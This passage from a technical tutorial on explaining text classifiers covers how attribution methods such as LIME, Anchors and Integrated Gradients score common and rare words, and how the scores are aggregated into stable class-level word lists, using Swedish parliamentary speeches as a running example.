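Suppose a model adds 0.05 to a speech's score for the Moderates each time "also" appears, and 1.0 if "unemployment" appears. A speech that contains "also" ten times and "unemployment" once scores 1.5.

| Comparison | "also" | "unemployment" |
|---|---|---|
| the speech with one token removed | 0.05 per occurrence | 1.0 |
| the speech with the word removed altogether | 0.5 | 1.0 |
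| a speech with typical counts, eight and zero | 0.1 | 1.0 |

"Unemployment" is 20 times as important as "also" when one token is removed, twice as important when the whole word is removed, and ten times as important when the reference is the typical count. All three figures are valid. The first measures the effect of a single use, the second measures the effect of never using the word, and the third measures how the speech differs from other speeches. The apparent size of a frequency signal therefore depends on the reference point, while the presence signal is 1.0 in all three comparisons.

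By default, LIME gives "also" a weight of 0.5 in this example. With `bow=False`, it gives each use 0.05. The anchor that Anchors returns depends on the score the model requires for the label. If 1.0 is enough, the anchor is "unemployment" alone, which doesn't show the frequency signal. If the label requires 1.2, at least four uses of "also" must remain in the text. The shortest anchor with sufficient precision is then "unemployment" and two of the ten uses of "also", and it omits the other eight even though they are identical.

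For a frequency signal, the typical count is usually the most informative reference. In the earlier Poisson example, with averages of ten and eight, a speech with ten occurrences of the common word gives 0.23 nats of evidence for A. But deleting all ten lowers the evidence by 2.23 nats, because a speech without the word would be strong evidence for B. This deletion score is almost ten times the evidence the word provides. For the rare word in that example, the evidence (2.26 nats) and the deletion score (2.30 nats) are nearly equal.

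Deletion can even give the wrong direction. If a speech contains the common word only four times, that low rate is 1.1 nats of evidence for B. Deleting the four occurrences moves the speech a further 0.9 nats towards B, so the word appears to have pushed the speech towards A. Each occurrence does push it towards A, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the word's rate in this speech also favours A.

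A logistic regression on word counts is easy to compare with a typical count by multiplying the word's weight by the difference between the actual and typical counts, which gives 0.05 × (10 − 8) = 0.1. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the baseline is a count of eight instead of zero. BERT does not take counts as input, so the analyst would have to delete two of the ten uses at random, record the change in the model's output, and average over several such choices. If the speech has fewer than eight uses, the analyst would have to insert some, and the result may depend on where they go. The typical count should also be adjusted for length, since a speech twice as long will normally contain about twice as many uses of "also".

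### Blank inputs and absent words

Deleting words or replacing them with placeholders also produces texts unlike those in the training data. Lopardo and colleagues warn that such meaningless sentences can fool a classifier. If a speech loses all its function words, BERT may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words. The software for Anchors can instead use BERT to generate replacement words, which keeps the text more natural but makes the score depend on those replacements.

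A blank input need not be neutral either. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores explain the output itself. With two parties, however, a probability near zero for the Moderates means near certainty for the Social Democrats, so a neutral baseline would give each party 0.5. If the classifier gives a blank speech a 0.7 probability of being by a Moderate and the real speech 0.8, the scores add up to only 0.1, and they explain how the real speech differs from the blank one rather than from an even guess.

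Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, encountered this problem with a DNA sequence classifier that averaged its internal values over all tokens. The classifier did not give equal probabilities to all classes when the sequence was empty or fully masked. To correct this, they had to apply the mask a second time, just before the averaging. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. At a minimum, the analyst should run the classifier on the blank input and report the output along with the scores.

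None of these methods, as normally used, can score a word that is absent from the text. LIME alters a text only by deleting words, and according to its documentation, it restricts explanations to words present in the document. This hardly matters for a rare word, because its absence is very slight evidence. But in the Poisson example, the absence of the common word from a speech gives 2 nats of evidence for class B, which multiplies the odds of B by more than seven. These methods give that absence no score, even though it may be the strongest clue in the speech. Lopardo and colleagues mention a proposal by other researchers to let Anchors use absent words.

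### Words in several pieces

BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and many methods score each piece separately. ferret, for instance, gives LIME the pieces instead of whole words. The analyst then has to merge the scores, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum.

Suppose BERT splits the Swedish word for unemployment insurance into three pieces with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, while "also" is a single piece with a score of 0.3.

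| Rule | "unemployment insurance" | "also" |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| mean | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| maximum | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The mean ranks "also" first, and the other rules rank "unemployment insurance" first. The choice of rule affects the balance between domain words and common words, because common words are usually single pieces and keep the same score under every rule. Long domain words, which Swedish forms easily by joining shorter ones, lose the most from averaging. The maximum ignores any piece that counts against the class.

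Summing the scores of a word's pieces is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, because it keeps the total score the same. With occlusion or LIME, the analyst can delete all the pieces of a word together, which makes merging scores unnecessary and avoids testing the classifier on fragments of words.

### Explaining thousands of speeches

A class explanation requires scores for many speeches, so the amount of computation matters. For the 2,000 speeches in the Swedish study, assuming 500 tokens each, the methods need roughly the following numbers of runs.

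| Method | Runs per speech | Runs for 2,000 speeches |
|---|---|---|
| relevance propagation | 1, forwards and backwards | 2,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, forwards and backwards | 40,000 to 600,000 |
| occlusion, one token at a time | 501 | about 1 million |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 50,000 | 100 million |

On a computer that classifies 200 speeches per second, occlusion would take about an hour and a half, and LIME about 14 hours. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible because the number of possible orders is far too large. The running time of Anchors varies with the text. In Lopardo and Garreau's experiments, it averaged 0.19 seconds for a restaurant review and 34 seconds for a film review, and some film reviews took far longer. At the film-review average, 2,000 texts would take 19 hours, even with a classifier much simpler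 than BERT.

Each run takes far more computation if the classifier is built on a large language model. When such a model runs on a company's servers, the analyst usually can't obtain gradients, which rules out Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation. The analyst can still use LIME and occlusion if the service returns a probability for each class.

Training a second network to produce the scores can reduce the computation needed. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, calculated LIME and SHAP scores (SHAP is a common way to approximate Shapley values) for about 400 sentences per class, then trained a small network to predict the scores from the classifier's embeddings. They report more than 92 percent agreement with the original methods, in about a hundredth of the time. Deleting the highest-scoring words reduced the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts whichever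 method had chosen them.

The experiments used BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, although the paper presents PLEX as a method for large language models. The sentences averaged 30 words, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long speeches. Because the network learns to imitate LIME or SHAP, it also learns their reference point. If LIME exaggerates the importance of "also", PLEX will too, although it needs less computation.

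Berman and colleagues avoid imitation by training a second network to produce a mask that fades out tokens while preserving the classifier's answer. Training took 38 rounds of about 20 minutes each, after which each explanation needs only one run of the masking network. With the masks applied, the classifier's accuracy in naming the genus fell only from 71.7 to 69.9 percent. But the masks left most of each sequence visible, with an average value of 0.73, where 1 means fully visible.

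Berman and colleagues tested the method only on DNA, and it may not suit frequency signals in text. Its training rewards masks that reveal continuous stretches, because these are easier to read. That could work for a passage on unemployment insurance, but uses of "also" are scattered through a speech, and the mask would tend to treat each one like the words around it.

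## Combining word scores into a list for the whole class

Scoring every word in 2,000 speeches of about 500 tokens each produces about a million attribution scores. To explain a class, the analyst must reduce these to one score per word and party. The rule for doing so, called the aggregation, can determine whether "the", "pension" or "herring" tops a party's list, even if the classifier and attribution method stay the same. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) found in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that the choice of rule matters and that LIME's own rule does not reliably represent a model's overall behaviour. Even SACX, which retrains the classifier many times and keeps the words that reappear, needs an aggregation rule within each run.

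### Choices before aggregation

The analyst first decides which texts to include. A list for the Moderates could come from speeches by Moderates, from speeches that the classifier labelled Moderate, or only from speeches that fit both descriptions. BERT mislabelled about 400 of the 2,000 Swedish speeches kept for explanation, so the decision affects about a fifth of them.

Using only correct predictions hides the words that mislead the classifier. For example, it would exclude the pro-immigration speeches by Austrian Social Democrats that the logistic regression assigned to right-wing parties, making "immigration" look like more reliable evidence than it is. A list meant to describe what the classifier relies on should draw on incorrect predictions too, and a separate list built only from the errors can help find faults.

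Arras and colleagues used every test post, whatever its true or predicted class. For each class, they calculated how strongly each word in each post supported it and listed the 30 highest-scoring words. They seem to have ranked words by their highest score in any post, which would explain how one post could put "she" on the linear model's list for medicine. The same model's list for space included the names "pat" and "henry". "Henry" occurred 201 times in the training data, 79 percent of them in posts about space. The neural network's lists also contained words that never occurred in the training data, because the network can use a new word's similarity to words it was trained on.

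The analyst must next decide how many words to keep from each text. Suppose "also" adds 0.02 to the Moderate score of each of 1,000 speeches, and "pension" adds 0.4 to each of 40. The totals are 20 and 16, so "also" ranks higher. But if the analyst keeps only the ten highest-scoring words per speech, "also" might qualify in just 100 speeches, and its total would drop to 2. "Pension" would qualify in all 40, so its total would stay at 16. A limit like LIME's default of ten words can therefore remove evidence that the classifier uses common-word frequencies before the scores are combined.

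Attribution scores can also be negative. With two classes, a word that counts against one counts for the other, so words with negative scores can go on the other class's list. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* for a classifier that tells human customers from chatbots. With nine parties, a word that counts against one could favour any of the other eight, so each party needs its own scores.

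Many tools drop the sign of each word's score before averaging. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting mean absolute attribution, the usual global score, as makeshift because local methods were not designed to give a global view. If "tax" scores 0.3 for the Moderates in 50 speeches and −0.3 in 50 others, its mean absolute score is 0.3 and its ordinary mean is zero. A reader given only the absolute mean can't see that the word favours neither party overall, while the ordinary mean alone hides the classifier's use of the word. Reporting both means shows that the word's effect depends on its context.

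### Why sums favour common words

The simplest rule adds up each word's scores over all the chosen texts. Dividing each total by the number of texts gives a mean but doesn't change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every word.

Sums favour common words, which is partly justified because many small contributions can matter more than a few large ones. But sums also accumulate noise, especially when the scores' signs are dropped. For example, "the" might have no effect on the classifier, while random error gives each of its 3,000 occurrences a score that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The absolute values would then add up to about 24, which puts "the" above "pension" at 16. With the signs kept, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would usually stay within about 1 of zero.

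A small but real effect accumulates across occurrences. If "also" adds 0.005 per occurrence, 3,000 occurrences add up to 15, far more than this amount of noise would produce. An analyst looking for frequency signals should therefore add signed scores. However, the errors cancel only if they are independent and centred on zero. If deleting any function word shifts BERT's output in the same direction, the errors will add up instead.

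### SP-LIME and its example texts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, use a version of the sum in SP-LIME, where SP stands for submodular pick. SP-LIME selects a few texts whose explanations together represent the model, for a reader with time to look at only a handful. It has four steps:

1. Run LIME on every text and put the scores in a table, with one row per text and one column per word.
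2. Calculate each word's importance as *I*(*w*) = √(Σ |score(*w*, *d*)|), where the sum runs over all texts *d*.
3. Pick the text whose explanation contains the words with the highest total importance.
4. Pick the text that adds the most importance from words not yet covered, and repeat until there are as many texts as the reader has time for.

For example, suppose "tax" has an importance of 3, "pension" and "school" 2 each, and "herring" 1. Speech A's explanation contains "tax" and "pension", speech B's contains "tax" and "herring", and speech C's contains only "school". SP-LIME picks A first because its words total 5. B's words total 4, but A already covers "tax", so B would add only 1. C would add 2, so SP-LIME picks it next.

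This greedy procedure makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. That guarantee depends on coverage being "submodular", which means that a text adds less coverage the more the earlier texts have already covered.

Ranking words by their importance scores also gives a word list, which is how Saynova and colleagues could use SP-LIME on the Swedish speeches. The square root doesn't change the order of this list, because the larger of two sums also has the larger square root. It does affect which texts are chosen, because it keeps a few very common words from dominating the total.

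*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) gives the same score with squares, as √(Σ score²). The two formulas agree if all scores are 0 or 1, but otherwise they can rank words differently. If one word has ten scores of 0.05 and another has a single score of 0.5, the absolute values add up to 0.5 for each word, and both get 0.71. The version with squares gives the first word 0.16 and the second 0.5. It favours words with a few strong effects, so it makes presence signals more prominent than frequency signals.

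### Three rules, three different winners

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, compared aggregation rules using a version of Anchors that tests single occurrences of words. An occurrence is an anchor if it is enough to preserve the label with high probability. For a word *w* and a class *c*, *A*⁺ is the number of occurrences of *w* that are anchors, and *A*⁻ is the number that are not. Both counts cover all texts that the classifier assigned to *c*, correctly or not.

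With these counts, the square-root rule of SP-LIME becomes √*A*⁺. The average rule, from van der Linden and colleagues, divides by all the word's occurrences:

average = *A*⁺ / (*A*⁺ + *A*⁻)

Mor and colleagues' own rule is a probability model. It assumes that the Anchors method makes mistakes, and that an occurrence marked as an anchor is a real one with probability α. Real anchors come from a distribution *q*, which gives the probability of each word as an anchor, while false anchors and all other words come from a distribution *p*. A word's expected share of the marked anchors is then α*q* + (1 − α)*p*. Its share of the non-anchors provides an estimate of *p*, and solving for *q* gives

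*q* = (1/α) × *A*⁺/Σ*A*⁺ − (1/α − 1) × *A*⁻/Σ*A*⁻

where Σ*A*⁺ and Σ*A*⁻ are the totals over all words. The analyst ranks the words by *q*. If the formula gives negative values, Mor and colleagues adjust all the scores in a way that keeps their order.

An invented example has 1,000 anchors and 49,000 non-anchors in total. The scores use α = 0.5, the value in Mor and colleagues' experiments.

| | "the" | "pension" | "herring" |
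|---|---|---|---|
| anchors | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| non-anchors | 2,950 | 10 | 0 |
| square root | **7.07** | 6.32 | 1 |
| average | 0.017 | 0.80 | **1** |
| probability model | 0.040 | **0.080** | 0.002 |

Each rule puts a different word first. The square-root rule does not count the 2,950 times that "the" was not an anchor. The average rule gives "herring" a perfect score from one occurrence, which could easily be a mistake. A common remedy is to remove words with fewer than five occurrences, but a word that was an anchor five times out of five still ranks above "pension", which was an anchor 40 times out of 50.

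The probability model compares a word's share of the anchors with its share of the non-anchors. "The" makes up 5 percent of the anchors and 6 percent of the non-anchors, so it is an anchor slightly less often than a randomly chosen word. "Pension" makes up 4 percent of the anchors but only 0.02 percent of the non-anchors.

The ranking depends on α. If α is 1, the analyst trusts every anchor, the second term disappears, and the ranking is the same as with the square root. In the example, "the" ranks first whenever α is above 0.83 and falls below "herring" when α is under about 0.19. An analyst using this rule should check whether the top of the list changes with α.

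None of these rules can recover the small contributions that anchor counts leave out. A use of "also" that shifts the output slightly is rarely enough by itself to keep the label in place. It then isn't an anchor, and its contribution counts as zero. The definition also produces uninformative anchors. If the classifier keeps its label under almost any change to a text, every word in that text is an anchor, including "the".

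### Rules that compare classes or texts

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed a rule that lowers the score of words that are important for several classes. As Mor and colleagues restate it for anchors, the analyst divides a word's square-root score in each class by its total over all classes. The entropy *H* of these shares measures how evenly the importance is spread, from zero for a word that matters to one class only, up to a maximum for a word that matters equally to all. The final score is

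(1 − (*H* − *H*min)/(*H*max − *H*min)) × √*A*⁺

where *H*min and *H*max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. If "the" is an anchor 50 times for each of two parties, its entropy is at the maximum and its score is zero. "Herring", with one anchor for one party and none for the other, keeps its full score of 1.

This rule can be too strict. If "pension" is an anchor 40 times for one party and ten times for the other, the square roots reduce the ratio from four to one to two to one. The entropy is then close to its maximum, and the word's score falls from 6.32 to 0.52, below that of "herring". The rule would penalize a word like "also" even more, since both parties use it and only the difference in how often they do is evidence. In Mor and colleagues' data, most words were anchors for at most one class, so the correction had little effect.

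NormLIME, from Ahern and colleagues, uses LIME scores and takes account of how much else is in each explanation. It multiplies a word's absolute score by the word's share of all the absolute scores in the same text. It then averages the result over the *n* texts in which the word has a score other than zero:

*S*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ |score(*w*, *d*)| × |score(*w*, *d*)| / Σₖ |score(*k*, *d*)|

Here *k* runs over all the words in text *d*. A class explanation uses only texts that the classifier assigned to that class.

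If "pension" has a score of 0.4 in a speech and ten common words have 0.06 each, so that the scores add up to 1, NormLIME gives "pension" 0.16 and each common word 0.0036. This makes "pension" 44 times as important as each common word, up from less than seven times. Together, the ten common words had more weight than "pension" in the original explanation, 0.6 against 0.4, but now they have less than a quarter of its weight. NormLIME therefore produces clean lists by suppressing the kind of evidence that common words provide. It can also favour rare words, because it averages only over texts that use the word.

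Ahern and colleagues recruited people with graduate degrees online, showed them class explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier, and asked which image best highlighted what distinguishes a digit from the others. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132. The survey measured plausibility, and it used images instead of words. Ahern and colleagues also report that NormLIME identified the features needed for accurate classification better than several other methods.

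### Testing a word list by removing its words

To test their rules on the model itself, Mor and colleagues deleted the listed words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They adapted a measure called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For a list of *k* words, it works as follows:

1. Take every text *d* that the classifier assigned to class *c*, and record the probability *f*(*d*) it gave to that class.
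2. Delete every occurrence of the highest-ranked word, then of the two highest-ranked words, and so on up to all *k*. Call the text without the first *i* words *d*ᵢ, and record *f*(*d*ᵢ) each time.
3. Add up the *k* drops, divide by *k* + 1, and average over all the texts:

AOPC = avg over *d* of [1/(*k* + 1) × Σᵢ (*f*(*d*) − *f*(*d*ᵢ))]

With a list of two words, a text's score might start at 0.9, fall to 0.6 without the first word and to 0.5 without both. The drops from 0.9 are 0.3 and 0.4, so the text contributes 0.7/3 = 0.23. A text that contains neither word contributes zero. High values mean the list contains words the classifier relies on, and a steep early rise means the most important ones come first.

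Mor and colleagues used lists of 20 words on four sets of short texts: tweets about the coronavirus, tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and Amazon reviews of toys and of home goods. The classifiers predicted the sentiment of the tweets and whether the reviews were spam. The test sets ranged from 3,000 to 12,500 texts. They excluded texts over 200 characters because single words have less influence in longer texts, which also yielded fewer anchors. They ran each comparison five times, with logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

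The average rule did worst with all three models. The probability model consistently had the steepest early rise and beat a simple baseline that ranked words by how often the classifier chose the class when the word was present. But the square-root and entropy rules performed about as well as the probability model. Mor and colleagues prefer their own rule because of the lists it produced, but acknowledge that AOPC does not measure this advantage.

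| Rule | Toy reviews, non-spam | Home reviews, spam |
|---|---|---|
| square root | "not", "but", "it", "the", "disappointment", "to" | "great", "love", "best", "good", "and", "my" |
| average | "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths" | "castle", "boys", "visited", "wars" |
| probability model | "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke", "small", "it" | "great", "love", "best", "excellent", "perfect", "loves" |

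The average rule did poorly partly because of the test. If each of 20 words appears in only one of 10,000 texts, deleting them all can change at most 20 texts. Even if the class probability fell from 1 to 0 in all 20, the average drop would be only 0.002. In the version of AOPC that van der Linden and colleagues used, the analyst deletes the *k* highest-ranked words found in each text, so every text loses words. The average rule did best in their tests of two-class problems. It may rank the words within a text well but still produce a poor short list for a class.

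The lists also don't show whether "the" and "to" are on the square-root list because of noise or because the classifier uses them. The similar AOPC values don't settle this, because both lists share strong words like "disappointment" and "broke", which may account for most of the drop. Deleting "the" and "to" separately from the content words would be more informative. The probability model also keeps some common words, such as "not" and "but", which head its list for toys and are plausible evidence in a complaint.

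In another experiment, Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences around words from the top ten and added them to every text with the opposite label. They then replaced the listed word with a similar one. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews reduced accuracy by 60 percent, but with "usual" in place of "small", the drop was 8 percent. A sentence with "disappointed" caused a drop of 32 percent, compared with 2 percent for "unsatisfied". The classifiers respond to these particular words and not only to the meaning of the sentences. However, they wrote the sentences by hand, and adding one word to a text tests only presence signals.

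### Making aggregation faster

Anchors is slow, and combining its scores requires running it on every word of every text. On 10,000 texts, this took Mor and colleagues almost two days with the published software and over an hour after they improved the code. Further shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster.

The software processes the texts one by one, starting with those the classifier is most confident about, and keeps a provisional list of the top 20 words. The user can stop it at any time and read the current list. The software stops testing any word that could not reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which saves 30 to 40 percent of the running time.

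Other shortcuts make each test less exact, on the grounds that errors in single texts matter less after aggregation. The software chooses replacement words from 50 suggestions instead of 500, which consistently improved the AOPC. It also requires less certainty that an occurrence is an anchor, which saved time and improved the list in all but one case. Lowering the required precision for words that had often been anchors before caused the largest loss of quality, perhaps because it makes an early mistake more likely to recur. Using all the shortcuts together was fastest but usually lowered the AOPC somewhat. About 80 percent of the words stayed the same, so about four words in a list of 20 would differ.

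Mor and colleagues also save time by excluding stop words and words with fewer than five occurrences. They consider stop words uninformative about the model and report a negligible loss of quality. But excluding stop words prevents an analyst from learning from the list whether the classifier uses the rate of "also". Excluding rare words is easier to defend, because a handful of occurrences provide little evidence about a class, however the scores are combined.

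### One list per class, or one for each kind of utterance

A list for a whole class can be too general to help with a particular text. Yuan and colleagues had this problem with their chatbot detector for customer-service conversations. They divided the customers' utterances by dialogue act (what the speaker is doing, such as stating the preferred area for a hotel), made separate lists for each act, and compared them with lists for the whole dataset.

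They used two aggregation rules, Mor and colleagues' rule and the log-odds ratio with a prior. For the log-odds ratio, they compared the words that had pushed the classifier towards "AI" with those that had pushed it towards "human", so the rule measured differences in attributions rather than in the texts. On a hotel dataset and a travel dataset, the lists by dialogue act had higher AOPC than the general lists for both classes and both rules. For lists of up to 20 words, all these differences were significant at the 5 percent level.

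When customers stated their travel needs, phrases like "any options?" and "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot, while "my wife" and "friends" pointed to a human. AOPC was lower for texts classified as human, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of human language. With more variety, fewer of the 20 listed words appear in any one text.

The narrower lists have an advantage partly for the same reason. Words typical of hotel requests are more likely to occur in a hotel request, so deleting them changes more of the relevant texts. The experiment therefore supports using narrower lists to explain individual texts, but it doesn't show that they describe the whole class better. Using narrower lists also gives the reader many lists instead of one. In a survey, 13 participants preferred the system's explanations to plain attribution scores in 69 percent of 52 responses,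 but those explanations also included full sentences and charts, so the result is weak evidence about aggregation.

Yuan and colleagues suggest grouping longer texts by topic. For parliamentary speeches, this could help separate words tied to the subject of a debate from words that a party's speakers use out of habit. If "pension" supports the Social Democrats only in debates on social insurance, its score may reflect who speaks in those debates. If "also" supports the same party in debates on defence, schools and taxes, the classifier has probably learned a pattern that depends less on topic, though it could still be the habit of a few members. Each topic has fewer speeches than the whole dataset, so its scores will be noisier.

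### When stop words dominate the list

Combining word scores can also fill a class list with stop words. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods with four models on eight datasets of documents such as letters, forms and receipts. For one model, LayoutLMv3, they also looked for words that mattered across whole classes in five of the datasets. They took the top 1 percent of words by attribution score in each document and counted how often each word appeared among them.

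Stop words dominated the word lists in every dataset. Some informative words also appeared, such as "Dear" and "Mr." for letters, and "University" and "Vol." for scientific publications. "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" appeared in several unrelated classes, probably because the documents come from the tobacco industry. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that, in document classification, the stop words may reflect a frequency bias, since they should not be relevant to any particular class.

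That explanation is plausible, but a raw count can't confirm it. If 40 percent of the words in the documents are stop words, a method that picked words at random would produce a top group with 40 percent stop words. The count therefore has to be compared with the share of stop words in the text:

| Stop words among the top 1 percent | Share in the text | Ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
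| 20% | 40% | 0.5 | the method selects them less often than chance |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | frequency alone explains the count |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | frequency alone does not explain the count |

Even in the first case, stop words could be the largest group on the list. Saifullah and colleagues also give all stop words the same label, "STOP". If their charts count them as one entry, that entry will almost inevitably rank above individual words like "Dear". The shared label could also hide differences between classes. For example, "you" might dominate in letters and "of" in scientific publications, but both would appear as "STOP". The ratio should therefore be calculated separately for each word and class.

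Even if a word's ratio is above 1, the classifier may not rely on the word itself. LayoutLMv3 receives the text, the position of each word and an image of the page, and the word scores in this analysis combine several of these inputs. A stop word can therefore rank high because of its position on the page. In the occlusion runs, Saifullah and colleagues also removed eight tokens at a time, so "of" next to "Department" could receive part of the score for "Department". Deleting one word at a time from the input of a text-only classifier would avoid both problems.

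The assumption that stop words are irrelevant to the class is also questionable. Letters address a reader and budgets are mostly tables, so the frequency of "you" could well help tell them apart.

The three methods that did best overall, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention, agreed little with each other. Raw attention uses the weights with which the network combines information from different tokens. On a collection of scanned documents, up to 80 percent of the features it ranked as most important came from the image, while most of those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients came from the text. With this much disagreement, even a perfect aggregation rule would produce different class lists from the same classifier, depending on the method. Saifullah and colleagues recommend relying on a method whose faithfulness has been established, and they consider occlusion a reasonable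 choice.

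## Checking that the list survives retraining

Saynova and colleagues trained BERT once and explained that one model. They dropped words that appeared in only one or two speeches, which guards against the quirks of individual speeches but not those of the model. Training again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, would probably have given about the same accuracy but might have produced a different list of words. An analyst who wants to describe how the parties talk, and not just how one network labels their speeches, needs to know how much the list would change.

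### Finding out what makes a list change

A list can change even without retraining. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same speech give slightly different scores, and a different set of 2,000 speeches would give different totals. The analyst measures the effect of each source of variation by changing it and holding the others fixed.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
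|---|---|---|
| random deletions in LIME | the explanation of each speech | the model and the speeches |
| choice of speeches | the aggregation, on speeches drawn again at random | the model and the attribution scores |
| random seed | training and explanation | the data split and the speeches explained |
| data split | training and explanation | the seed and the speeches explained, which stay out of every training set |

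The choice of speeches takes the least computation to test, because it requires no new runs of the classifier. The analyst draws 2,000 speeches from the original 2,000 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and adds up the existing scores again. Drawing speakers with all their speeches, instead of single speeches, also shows whether a word is on the list because of a few members.

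If the list changes when LIME runs twice on the same model, the analyst should use more altered texts before retraining the model. Quadrupling the number of altered texts roughly halves the random error. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation don't have this source of variation because they involve no random sampling.

Each test produces several lists. A common way to compare two lists is their Jaccard overlap, the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both. Two 20-word lists that share 15 words have an overlap of 15/25 = 0.6. *LEMON* (2021), which explains models that match database records, defines stability as the expected similarity between two explanations of the same input. It also warns that keeping only the most important features adds instability, because a tiny change in score can move a feature in or out of the list. A rank correlation over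 all the words avoids this cut-off, so it is worth reporting alongside the overlap.

Retrained models also disagree about some labels, and if two models attribute a speech to different parties, their explanations ought to differ. For this reason, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of image classifiers, compares explanations only where the prediction stays the same. The same rule makes sense for text classifiers.

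### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The seed alone can have a large effect. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed. The seed determined the initial weights of the final layer, the order of the training texts, and which units the network temporarily switched off during training.

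They then selected the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracy ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 percent. On a test set of 1,000 articles, the difference between the best and the worst was not statistically significant, so accuracy was no reason to prefer any of them. For two short news texts that all the models labelled alike, they scored the words with relevance propagation and compared the explanations from half of the models with those from the other half. The correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means unrelated ones.

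In another news article, two of the models emphasised punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions such as "que" (that) and "et" (and), while a third emphasised the nouns for "parties", "government" and "the European Union". This is only one hand-picked article, but it illustrates that whether a classifier seems to rely on common words or on domain words can depend on the seed.

For a more convenient measure, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, propose the correlation with the mean explanation. In its leave-one-out form, it works as follows:

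1. Explain the same text with *m* equally accurate models that agree on its label. This gives a table with one row per model and one column per word.
2. Set one row aside and average the others, word by word.
3. Calculate the correlation between the row set aside and that average.
4. Repeat for every row and average the *m* correlations.

The analyst leaves each model out of its own average because any explanation correlates with an average that includes it. To get a confidence interval, the analyst converts each correlation ρ to *F* = arctanh(ρ), which makes the values roughly normally distributed. With *m* models, the interval for the mean of *F* is the mean plus or minus 2σ/√*m*, where σ is the standard deviation of *F*. Applying tanh to the ends of the interval converts them back to correlations. If the mean of *F* is 0.6 and σ is 0.3, the average correlation is about 0.54, with an interval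 of 0.39 to 0.66 for ten models and 0.49 to 0.58 for 100.

The measure doesn't change if one model scores every word higher by the same amount, and it doesn't show which words cause the disagreement. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert recommend plotting the spread of scores for each word as well. They also note that a low average could hide clusters, such as one group of models that agree on the nouns and another that agree on the punctuation.

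In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used this measure to find out when explanations are stable. They trained 200 models on each dataset and compared equally accurate ones. In their simplest dataset, every sentence had ten words, and the classes differed only in whether the sentence contained the name "John" or "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable, and only the name scored high. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

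The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for the second class fell to about 0.7, because relevance propagation can't score a missing word. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word tended to receive the most relevance.

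Finally, Loncour and colleagues compared two realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for models that separated news from opinion. They think this is because the two sciences have more distinctive words. But the abstracts were also in English, while the news and opinion texts were in French. The abstracts were shorter too, with an average of 148 tokens against 339, and the models classified them more accurately. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap in stability.

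Stability also depends on the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that the stability ranking of three chest X-ray networks changed when the attribution method changed. A claim that a party classifier's explanations are stable should therefore name the method.

### SACX: keeping the words that reappear

Stable Attribution Class Explanation, or SACX, makes retraining part of the class explanation itself. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, developed it on 38,760 English web texts in eight classes, called registers, such as Narrative (which includes news and sports reports), How-to and Interactive discussion. A text could belong to more than one. The method has six steps:

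1. Split the texts at random, with 67 percent for training and 33 percent for validation, and keep each class's share the same.
2. Load XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, add a new decision layer with random weights, and train both.
3. Classify the validation texts, counting a class as predicted if its probability is above 0.7. Run Integrated Gradients on the correct predictions.
4. Scale the scores in each text so that their squares add up to 1. Give a word in several pieces the highest score of any piece, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words in the text.
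5. Average each word's scores for each class.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 100 times. Keep the words selected in at least 70 percent of the rounds, drop those that occur in fewer than five texts, and rank the rest by average score.

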